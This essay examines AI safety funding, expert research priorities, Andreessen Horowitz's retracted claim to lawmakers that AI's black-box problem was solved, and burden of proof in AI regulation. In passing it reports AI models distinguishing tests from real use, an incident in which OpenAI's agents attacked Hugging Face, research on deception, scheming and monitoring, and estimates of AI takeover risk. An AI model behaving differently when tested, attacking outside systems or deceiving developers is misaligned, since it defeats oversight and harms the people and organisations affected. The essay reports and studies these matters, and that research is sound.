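MIRI's finances suggest that its change of belief caused its change of work. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser, so it was under little pressure to adopt a message that donors would like. When MIRI (2025) did hold a fundraiser, it didn't know how many past funders would support the new work. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, within its annual range of $5.4–7.7 million for 2019–2024, so its pessimism had changed the kind of work it funded much more than the amount it spent. It projected spending of about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach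 and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, toward a goal of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves. These gifts came at least two years after MIRI changed course, so they can't have caused the change, but they make it easier to maintain.

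### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then having that system solve the rest of the problem.

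The plan assumed that a human-level AI researcher would arrive early enough to be useful, that people could tell whether its work was sound, and that four years would be enough. It was also partly circular, because OpenAI would need to solve part of the alignment problem before it could trust the AI to solve the rest. Supporters can answer that a human-level system should be easier to align than a superhuman one, and that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. The strength of this answer depends on whether a flaw in alignment research is more like a mistake in a proof, which a careful reader can find, or a design fault that shows up only in use.

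OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over the next four years. Leike wrote that this was the largest investment in alignment ever made and probably exceeded everything humanity had spent on it before, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The promise didn't cover computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been only 2.5% of it three years later.

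About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into other research (Goldman 2024, citing Bloomberg). That August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. In *AI #189*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI had fired three safety employees.

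The original deadline was July 2027. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious", so it isn't a failed prediction. The team lasted less than a year, so we can't tell whether four years would have been enough. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI's stated belief also influenced its spending less than the announcement suggested. Nobody had shown in the meantime that the problem was solved or hopeless, either of which would have been a reason to spend less on it.

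A company gives up nothing by acknowledging uncertainty about a problem, but computing power it uses for safety cannot be used for products. A promise to fund research is therefore better evidence of what a company believes if outsiders can check whether it delivers the money or computing power.

### Disappointing results at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in using sparse autoencoders to find nameable features. In March 2025 it reported an experiment in which simpler classifiers were better at recognising harmful requests, and said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority as a result. Later that year, the team turned more broadly to pragmatic work.

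This is the clearest case of evidence changing a research plan, because the results came before the change and the team cited them as its reason. The team's doubt was limited to one method and its practical usefulness, and the same researchers continued to work on interpretability. MIRI doubted that the technical field as a whole would succeed in time, which no single experiment could have settled.

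Abandoning a method because of a few poor results can be a mistake, since a failure may show only that the problem is hard, as in Wu's model. It helps if teams don't all abandon a method at once.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, attributes the differences between research programmes partly to uncertainty about what a successful result would look like. It considers which safety task each method helps with, and whether people could do that task just as well without interpretability. Researchers who can't tell whether they are succeeding can't learn much from their failures, and the survey lists better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks among the field's most pressing needs.

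### Ignorance as a reason for public money

Governments can also cite ignorance as a reason to fund research. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which was mainly about speeding up American AI development. The plan acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced systems were poorly understood and that experts often couldn't explain why a model produced a particular output. This made the systems hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake.

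The plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, control (keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness against attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. The plan also recommended prioritising these subjects in the government's next AI research strategy and holding events where academics would test AI systems for faults.

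People can accept this case for research without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe, so it can win support from those who would reject Anthropic's pessimistic scenario. A general who can't predict what a system will do has a reason to fund interpretability even if he thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense. The argument gives funders less reason to spend money on dangers that would arise only in much more capable systems, since those dangers don't stop anyone from using today's systems.

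The Action Plan set no budget for the programme, and only Congress can appropriate federal money. Two months earlier, the same administration had asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026, but the NSF also funds work as varied as telescopes and science teaching, so we can't tell from its total budget how much went to interpretability. The plan is therefore good evidence that a government will accept ignorance as a reason for research, but only weak evidence that it will fund that research.

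### How much money there is

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety funding. AI companies don't report their safety spending separately, and much of the work could count as either safety or ordinary product development. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

The best-known comparison of interpretability with work on making AI more capable is a guess by Yudkowsky and Soares. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they supposed that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much money. For every $100 billion spent on more capable AI, that would mean $10 million for interpretability, enough for 20 researchers at $500,000 each. This looks low for a field with teams at several AI companies, so the guess about money may be wrong by a large factor. Even if interpretability's true share were ten times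 as large, it could still be a very small field compared with work on more capable AI.

Some figures for individual funders and organisations are firmer. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) mentions two large sums from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving. Mowshowitz reports a prize from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also provided MIRI's matching grant.

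| Money for AI safety | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's spending in 2025 | $7.1 million | Its own estimate in December 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy's grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks | $25 million | Grants made |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals in 21 research areas | $40 million | Planned spending |
| Prize for helping AI laboratories inspect one another | $5–20 million | Offer, October 2026 |
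| Interpretability funding as a share of spending on more capable AI | 0.01% | Guess for early 2025 |

These sums shouldn't be added together, since they cover different periods and mix plans with completed grants. They are tiny compared with the optimal spending in Jones's model, which in most runs was more than one per cent of US GDP, or above about $300 billion a year.

Funders' doubts may also affect which work they fund. Yudkowsky and Soares recall telling a large foundation about ten years earlier to spend $1 billion on interpretability if it could find a way, but it didn't. They had thought interpretability would suit a foundation because a grantmaker could tell good work from bad more easily than in MIRI's own kind of research. A funder unsure which approach will succeed naturally prefers results it can judge, even if the most valuable work is harder to judge.

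### What experts would do with $10 million

O'Brien and colleagues tried to reduce this uncertainty by asking researchers where extra money would do the most good. They invited 515 people and received answers from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. Their list had 105 areas of technical research, and they encouraged people to rate only the ones they knew. Respondents scored their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One was that solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers then ranked the areas by multiplying the average scores:

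promise = importance × tractability

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
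| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| Explaining how language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |

The two interpretability areas tied for 12th place. Explaining how language models reason got the highest possible score for importance, but respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows, scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger, multi-year programmes.

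The ranking rests on very few answers. Only three people scored the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it 3 instead of 5, its promise score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have dropped to sixth place. The researchers advise treating the results as a rough guide.

The questions also favoured work with quick, measurable results. An expert who thought an area needed $500 million and ten years would have had to give it a low score for tractability, however valuable a solution might be. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but the researchers had recruited many of them by looking for people who had written papers in those areas. People tend to think well of their own fields, and many of these respondents could benefit from the funding they recommended.

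The survey didn't cover how much money each area was already receiving, which matters because, in Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra dollar buys more in a smaller field. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes closer to what a funder needs to know. More than 20 experts identified priorities for AI security, and the measure of cost-effectiveness accounted for importance, the effort required and how much others were already doing about the problem.

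### Broken promises and answered questions

Researchers who want funding have a reason to sound sure of success, but the history of AI suggests that this can backfire. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill concluded in a report for the British government's science funders that no part of the field had yet produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Britain then cut its support.

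The funding cuts and loss of interest that followed such disappointments became known as AI winters. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) recounts the computer scientist James Hendler's explanation of the AI winter of the 1980s. Hendler thought that US government cuts in the 1970s had a delayed effect, because existing projects took five to ten years to run out. He also blamed cheaper hardware, which upset the balance of power within research. In his view, AI researchers had also "disowned" expert systems, programs that were succeeding in industry, in favour of topics where they had made less progress.

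Broken promises were only one cause of the AI winters. Researchers not only promised too much but also understated what they had already achieved, and both made the field look less successful. Another cause of the 1970s cuts in the United States was that Congress had restricted military funding in 1969 to research with a direct military purpose. Officials who had to save money could cite a disappointing report even if it had not persuaded them.

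AI safety could face a similar reaction if its researchers promise a solution by a certain year and miss the deadline. They can reduce this risk by promising work they control, such as testing whether a method finds planted faults, and by describing a full solution as a hope. This may raise less money at first, but it makes one missed deadline less likely to discredit the whole field.

Claiming that a question is answered can also threaten research, even when the claim is true. In February 2016 Larry Marshall, chief executive of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wrote to his staff that its climate models and measurements had helped prove the climate was changing. He wrote that "that question has been answered" and that the new question was what to do about it. CSIRO planned to cut up to 350 jobs over two years, many of them in climate research, and to hire people with other skills.

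Marshall had good reason to be confident that people were warming the planet, since the evidence was overwhelming. His mistake, according to the thousands of scientists who protested, was to think that knowing this was enough. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how far the sea will rise at that spot and by when. Adapting to climate change depended on the models and measurements that CSIRO planned to cut back.

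It is hard to tell whether Marshall's belief caused the cuts or served to justify them. The government had reduced CSIRO's funding in 2014, so the agency already had to choose between programmes. But Marshall also wanted to move staff into new fields, and the planned hiring suggests that his belief was more than an excuse. After the protests, CSIRO scaled back the job losses. In August 2016 a new science minister told it to make climate research a priority again, with 15 more jobs and A$37 million over ten years. Scientists were no less sure than before that the climate was changing, so political pressure is the most likely reason for the reversal.

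A funder might hear that researchers can now explain some of a model's behaviour and wrongly conclude that interpretability research is finished. It might also hear that AI is certainly dangerous and wrongly conclude that only campaigning is worth funding.

### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Some people who work on AI policy think a lack of political will now matters more than a lack of research. They say companies and governments don't apply the safety measures they already know about. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, once thought that solving misalignment would take a brilliant new idea. He later said that about 40 measures, none of which seemed especially hard, would probably deal with much of the problem. But he also said he had become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies would adopt.

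Another example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes the ingredients of a biological weapon harder to obtain. Experts have recommended screening for years and the AI Action Plan endorsed it, but by mid-2026 the United States still had no general legal requirement to screen orders.

Whether more research or more political will would help most depends on how much of each there already is. Suppose known measures could remove 40% of a risk if companies applied them fully, but companies apply only a quarter of them, removing 10%. Research that raised the potential reduction from 40% to 50% would increase the actual reduction to 12.5%. Persuading companies to apply half the existing measures would increase it to 20%. But if companies already applied nearly all of them, further persuasion would achieve little and research would be the better investment.

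Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt has tried to estimate how much political will would reduce the risk of AI taking over. He put the risk at about 45% if companies and governments try about as hard as they do now. He first put it at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement, but later raised that to about 19%. These are one researcher's judgements, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are. Part of the benefit would come from research, because an agreement that slowed AI down would give researchers more time to make it safe.

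One objection is that the known measures are meant for systems about as capable as people. They may not work on a superintelligence, and advocates of this view generally admit that nobody knows how to align one. Campaigners could also persuade a government to adopt a poor rule that is then hard to change. Research can create political will too, since campaigners can show a minister a convincing experiment in which a model deceives its developers. Some people who call for more advocacy run advocacy groups, so they have as much of an interest in the answer as the researchers who rated their own fields.

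Their best reply is that using the known measures would also produce knowledge. If companies had to report incidents and let outsiders test their models, researchers would learn which safeguards fail and how often. MIRI's pessimism, Anthropic's portfolio and Shlegeris's list all rest on guesses about how hard the problem is, and the reports and test results would help show which guess is closest.

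## Claims to understand AI made to lawmakers

Most politicians don't study AI full time, so they rely on what others tell them about it. According to If Anyone Builds It, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told politicians in the United States and Britain in late 2023 and early 2024 that advocates of AI safety guidelines often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm, which invests in AI companies, didn't name the advancements.

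### The letter, the forum and the Lords

The first known version is a November 2023 open letter to President Joe Biden. Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the firm feared that it would lead to restrictions on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter. So did LeCun, the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack, who runs a startup that hopes to build artificial general intelligence, and about a dozen others.

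On 6 December, Martin Casado, one of the firm's partners, took part in a Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) told the senators that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". The wording differs slightly from the letter's, so someone had revised the sentence but kept the claim.

The firm also sent the claim to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was investigating large language models. *If Anyone Builds It* places this after the letter to Biden, and the firm must have sent it by 29 January 2024, when the Lords ordered the committee's report to be printed. Extracts in the firm's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* closely match Casado's Senate statement, with Britain in place of America. Both warn that the country could lose its "place as a technological beacon".

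Casado's statement gave four main reasons not to restrict open-source AI. Thousands or even millions of people could check open code for flaws, which would make it safer. Restrictions would let a few large companies control AI. They would also shut out academics who can't afford to build their own models, and help China overtake the United States.

Of Casado's four arguments, only the one about safety depended on the black-box claim. Public checking works for ordinary software because programmers can read the code, but nobody can read a language model's weights in that way. Casado therefore had to either say that researchers had solved this problem or admit that the comparison with ordinary software was weak.

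He could have made a more modest argument that was true. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) points out that auditors who can only query a model learn less than auditors who can examine its weights and activations. Fuller access lets them attack the model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to see what changes. "Black box" here means a system that outsiders aren't allowed to look inside. Publishing the weights removes that restriction but doesn't explain what the weights mean.

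### Retractions without a correction

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. He said it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Lovely's *Lies and deception* also quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus".

Two of the people responsible later conceded that the statement was false. Casado did so when pressed. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Lovely reported in 2024 that Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter page several months after retracting it, and that neither he nor the firm had answered a request for comment.

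These concessions make it hard to say what kind of error this was. Carmack was careless, since he can't have weighed the evidence for a sentence he hadn't read. The firm was badly overconfident if it believed the claim and lying if it knew better, and Lovely concludes that it was lying. The revised wording in the Senate statement shows that the claim wasn't a slip in one document, but not what anyone at the firm believed.

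Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any of the signatories contacted either government to correct the record. They are campaigners, and they could have missed a private letter. However, the copy of Casado's statement on the website of Senator Chuck Schumer, who hosted the forum, includes no correction.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee accepted more than one submission from the same witness. Its publications page lists a late submission from Britain's technology department, which had already sent evidence. Peers didn't debate the committee's report until November 2024, after Casado and Carmack had both admitted that the claim was wrong, so a correction would still have been useful.

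### What the Lords committee wrote

If the committee had believed the firm, its report would probably have described the black-box problem as solved, or at least as disputed. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) does neither. It describes models as black boxes in at least four places:

| Subject | What the report says | Whose evidence it cites there |
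|---|---|---|
| How a model reaches an answer | It isn't always possible to trace how an input leads to an output | Sense about Science, a charity |
| Use in high-stakes work | Black-box processes are hard to interpret, and it is unclear how quickly to adopt the models | Royal Statistical Society, Royal Academy of Engineering, Oxford Internet Institute, Microsoft, Google and others |
| Power, water and other vital services | A sudden failure could be extremely hard to put right | No one in particular |
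| Bias and accountability | The models are very complex and poorly understood | Alan Turing Institute and Royal Statistical Society |

John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the committee that civil aviation engineers design software so that they can find and fix a sudden fault quickly. When a failure disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, they found the bug within 45 minutes. McDermid didn't think anyone could analyse a language model this way yet.

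The firm's submission was one of many. The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses, reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence and had Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, as its adviser. It was therefore more likely to catch a false claim about computer science than a politician who received the claim directly.

The committee did use the firm's evidence on other subjects, including the danger of losing commercial advantage to countries with different values and the market power of a few companies with closed models. It also quoted the firm's warning that large AI businesses might use "speculative claims of AI risk" to obtain a "government-protected cartel". Fear of regulatory capture, where an industry gets rules written to suit itself, became one of the report's main themes.

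Some of the committee's conclusions were close to what Andreessen Horowitz wanted. The committee urged the government to make competition an explicit policy objective, and said a total ban on openly available models would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. But Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that releases open models, had asked for almost the same competition policy, and others had also warned of regulatory capture. The committee would have had good grounds for both conclusions even if Andreessen Horowitz had not written to it.

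The committee disagreed with the firm about the safety of open models. It accepted that a community of users can find and fix security problems quickly, but added that the same openness helps people misuse the models. It wanted Britain's AI Safety Institute to examine whether developers could safely publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model, and it called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models. It would have had less reason to ask for either if it had thought researchers could now read a model's reasoning.

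### The Lords' view of existential risk

The report's summary says that concerns about existential risk are "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The firm's claim might have influenced this part of the report the most. A committee that believed the claim would have had good reason to worry less, because people who could read a model's reasoning might notice it planning something harmful and stop it in time.

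The committee gave different reasons, saying that systems capable of posing such a risk didn't exist and citing researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute who thought current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those required. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, a company that sells language models, saw no strong existential risk from them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that language models were only "a piece of the puzzle" and couldn't yet carry out long-term plans. However, he couldn't say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to solve this.

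These are mostly arguments about what models can do and when, which don't depend on whether anyone understands their inner workings. The chapter cites Andreessen Horowitz once in this discussion, alongside a lawyer's oral evidence, for the view that fears of extinction distract from more limited and immediate risks. The committee also hoped that concern would decline "as our understanding of this technology grows", which suggests it did not take the firm's evidence to mean that models' inner workings were already understood.

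So nothing in the report links its judgement to the black-box claim. The firm may still have helped persuade the committee that talk of extinction was a distraction, but other witnesses said that too.

The committee found a "remote chance" of existential risks materialising, and thought it "highly likely" that none would do so within ten years. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means about 80–90% and a "remote chance" means at most about 5%. If the committee used the words in that sense, it left a 10–20% chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade, which is more than a remote chance and does not justify calling people's concerns exaggerated. If by "highly likely" it meant something much closer to certainty, it needed stronger evidence than a disagreement between Blunsom and Russell.

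A member of the House of Lords made a similar complaint when peers debated the report on 21 November 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, the member said that ruling out extinction for three years was "not very reassuring" to anyone who hoped to live longer than that. The member had discussed the danger with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to warn about it. The speech did not mention the committee's judgement about the next ten years, but the objection applies to that too.

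### The claim's reception in Washington

Casado made his claim in front of people who knew it was wrong. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 outside participants, including Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, also took part.

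The claim's conclusion gained more acceptance than the claim itself. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that competition in the open-source community could be a powerful tool for improving safety and security, but only if leading developers took a more modular approach. Casado's argument may have contributed to this view, but people had been defending open-source software on security grounds for decades, and another speaker, Andrew Ng, was also a well-known supporter of open AI models.

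In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, Schumer and the three other senators who had organised the forums, published its recommendations. The senators noted that people had called some AI systems "black boxes", and wrote that opacity might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. They gave no sign of thinking this problem was solved, and wanted other Senate committees to consider whether and when to require explanations. They also included explainability among the subjects that deserved federal research money.

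The letter to Biden arrived too late to affect his executive order, though it could have influenced how officials carried the order out. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models for the time being, which was what the firm wanted. It said there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the models in case that changed. This argument relies on uncertainty, and it would have been a strange one to make if officials believed the models were fully understood.

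Andreessen Horowitz made the claim to politicians, but there is little sign that any of them believed it and no sign that it changed a decision. Official reports can't rule out a smaller effect. A senator who never mentioned the claim in public may have found it reassuring, and a busy official who heard both the claim and the denials may have wrongly concluded that experts were divided.

In 2024 the firm also claimed that a shutdown requirement in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would kill open-source AI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it had never required developers to be able to shut down modified versions outside their control. Lovely reports that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li repeated the claim in *Fortune* without disclosing that the firm had invested in her company. Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi then cited Li when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited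 Pelosi's opposition in a letter. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill. This sequence shows influential people passing on a false claim, though it doesn't prove that the claim caused the veto. There is no comparable record of people passing on the claim about black boxes.

### Whether researchers had oversold their work

The firm never said which "recent advancements" it meant. It may have meant a result Anthropic published in October 2023, a month before the letter to Biden. Its researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find thousands of nameable features in a tiny one-layer language model. Anthropic said it felt, for the first time, that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. An investor could have taken this to mean the problem was nearly solved, but nobody has shown that the firm had this result in mind.

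Some people in AI safety think publicity like this makes false claims more likely. When Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, a critic argued that if politicians come to believe interpretability is solved, headline claims such as "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" will be partly to blame. The headline is true, but a reader who doesn't know the field can't tell from it how much of the model those features leave unexplained.

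Another commenter replied that Anthropic had been clear about the limits. Chris Olah, who led its interpretability work, had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, although the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. According to the paper, it was unclear whether its measurements captured what the researchers cared about. A third person blamed only Andreessen Horowitz and denied that Anthropic's publicity had misled the firm.

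The critic accepted most of this but still thought it reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, in case someone with an interest in the outcome misuses their results. He conceded that this would take time and might not be worth it.

The dates support Anthropic's defenders a little. The work on Claude 3 Sonnet came out six months after the letter, so it can't have caused the claim, though the October result could have. Nanda's reply supports them more, because if almost any researcher would have known that the claim was false, the firm could have found out by asking one. It presumably had easy access to one, since LeCun signed the letter.

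A caveat deep in a technical paper helps only people who read that far, and a politician's adviser may read only the headline. Researchers could include one sentence in the summary about what a method can't yet do, such as certify that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive. This would take little effort, and officials could quote the sentence when responding to a lobbyist. It probably wouldn't have stopped Andreessen Horowitz from making its claims, because the firm didn't cite any research.

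### Whether mystery is good for business

Andreessen Horowitz had a financial reason to say that people understand AI. Some critics accuse AI companies of profiting from the opposite claim, that nobody understands it. A product that even its makers can't explain sounds powerful, and a company whose product does harm can say that no one could have foreseen it.

Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argues that better, more focused training data would produce better, more focused tools, but that companies want general-purpose systems as "a spiritual quest or a quest for business monopoly". As an example of quasi-religious language, it cites Elon Musk's promise of an AI that would seek the maximum truth and try to understand the universe. The product, Grok, was a standard language model.

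The critics are right that some of the mystery comes from companies' secrecy. A developer knows what data it used, how it trained the model and which faults its tests found, and it can choose whether to publish this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* lists such information among the things auditors need besides access to the model. A company that withholds its training records and then calls its model a mystery is conflating secrecy with scientific ignorance. Politicians can require disclosure, but no law can make a company explain weights that it doesn't understand.

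The scientific ignorance is real, however, and people who don't make money from chatbots acknowledge it too. They include the Royal Statistical Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which both told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that these models are difficult to interpret, and academics such as McDermid and Russell, whose evidence was unflattering to the industry. If companies had invented the mystery, independent researchers would have a strong reason to expose it, since explaining how a leading model works would make a scientist famous.

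Admitting ignorance probably doesn't help a company avoid responsibility either. A court or regulator can ask why a developer released a product it couldn't explain instead of waiting, testing more or limiting what the product could do. In its recommendations, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group likewise treats opacity as a reason a system may be unfit for some uses. Under such a rule, a company would benefit from persuading officials that its system was well understood, which is a reason to expect more claims like Andreessen Horowitz's.

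People can avoid responsibility by claiming that a system is reliable just as well as by claiming that it is mysterious. The Lords committee mentions the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because money seemed to be missing from their accounts. The shortfalls often came from faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. People had written Horizon line by line, and experts could have examined it, but for years the Post Office insisted that it was robust, and courts accepted this.

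## Uncertainty as a reason for governments to act or to wait

From 1999, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. The accused Post Office branch managers struggled to do so, because the Post Office and its supplier held the records of faults in the Horizon computer system. A burden of proof determines which side must produce evidence, and which side wins if there is none. It matters most when evidence is scarce or when one side holds most of it, and both are true of advanced AI. Governments have no general rule for who must prove what before they regulate AI, and much of the argument about regulation is over what that rule should be.

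### The evidence dilemma

Governments that regulate AI early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this choice the evidence dilemma. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. It makes no policy recommendations.

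Governments face a dilemma over whether to act or wait because AI systems change faster than anyone can study their effects. Bengio and colleagues add that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that developers have reasons to withhold important information. The evidence is robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

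The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the risk of acting early as the risk that a measure would prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds the possibility that it would be harmful. This is a more serious risk than wasting money on an unnecessary rule, because a harmful rule could increase the danger, for instance by moving development to a country with less oversight.

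Waiting for evidence can also mean waiting for an accident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people learned things about how such systems behave that earlier tests hadn't shown. They could use the lesson because the damage was limited, but a government can't count on limited damage from every danger.

### Who has to prove what

Bullock (2026) describes two opposite responses to uncertainty. Supporters of "permissionless innovation" would let companies develop AI freely while the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Supporters of a strict precautionary principle would restrict the most advanced models until developers adequately prove that they are safe. If nobody can prove whether such a model is safe, its developer could proceed under the first approach but would face restrictions under the second.

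In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 colleagues proposed that the standard of evidence should depend on the policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as saying that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". A ban on publishing model weights would require such evidence, while a request for test results might not. Bommasani's group wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing technology. If a would-be poisoner can already find a recipe with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats it adds little risk.

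To produce the evidence, the group later proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith. It also suggested agreeing in advance which evidence would lead to which response, which people can do even if they disagree about whether a danger will appear.

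A high standard of evidence also requires someone to judge when the evidence meets it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy, and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, create one. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors describe disagreements in standard terms tied to ranges of probability instead of forcing agreement. But the panel has published six main assessments in 37 years, which is much too slow for AI. Bommasani also concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, though he thinks it could manage the conflict of interest. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI.

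*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the evidence dilemma itself and criticises the 2025 report for speaking of "impending risk" while admitting that the evidence is limited. Its author thinks extinction from AI is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and would prepare for AI emergencies only as part of a country's general crisis preparations. A commenter replied that no burden of proof exists until a court or legislature sets one. The commenter also argued that doing nothing is a decision too, and that a lack of scientific evidence doesn't make it any more scientific.

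The author answered that money spent on AI could go to a cause with well-proven benefits. This is a good argument about how a charity should spend a fixed budget, but it is weaker against a law that requires companies to report accidents, since such a law takes little money from other causes.

### A decision with numbers

A government can avoid arguing about the burden of proof if it compares the cost of a rule with the harm the rule is likely to prevent. It should act if:

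probability of the harm > cost of the rule / (size of the harm × share of the danger the rule removes)

Suppose a rule costs 1 unit, the harm would cost 100, and the rule halves the harm's probability. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of harm without the rule is above 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2%. A government can therefore justify the rule without showing that the harm is likely.

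Suppose honest estimates of the probability run from 1% to 10%. If 1% is right, the rule prevents an average loss of 0.5 and costs 1, so the government loses 0.5 by acting. If 10% is right, the rule prevents an average loss of 5, and the government gains 4. Wrongly doing nothing therefore loses eight times as much as wrongly acting. If the government thinks one of these two figures is correct, it should act as long as it gives the higher one more than a one-in-nine chance.

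Waiting looks better if research will soon show which figure is right. The table gives the government's average loss, counting both the harm and the cost of the rule, and assumes that the two figures are equally likely:

| Policy | Loss if the probability is 1% | Loss if it is 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never make the rule | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Make the rule now | 1.5 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Wait for the research, with no danger in the meantime | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
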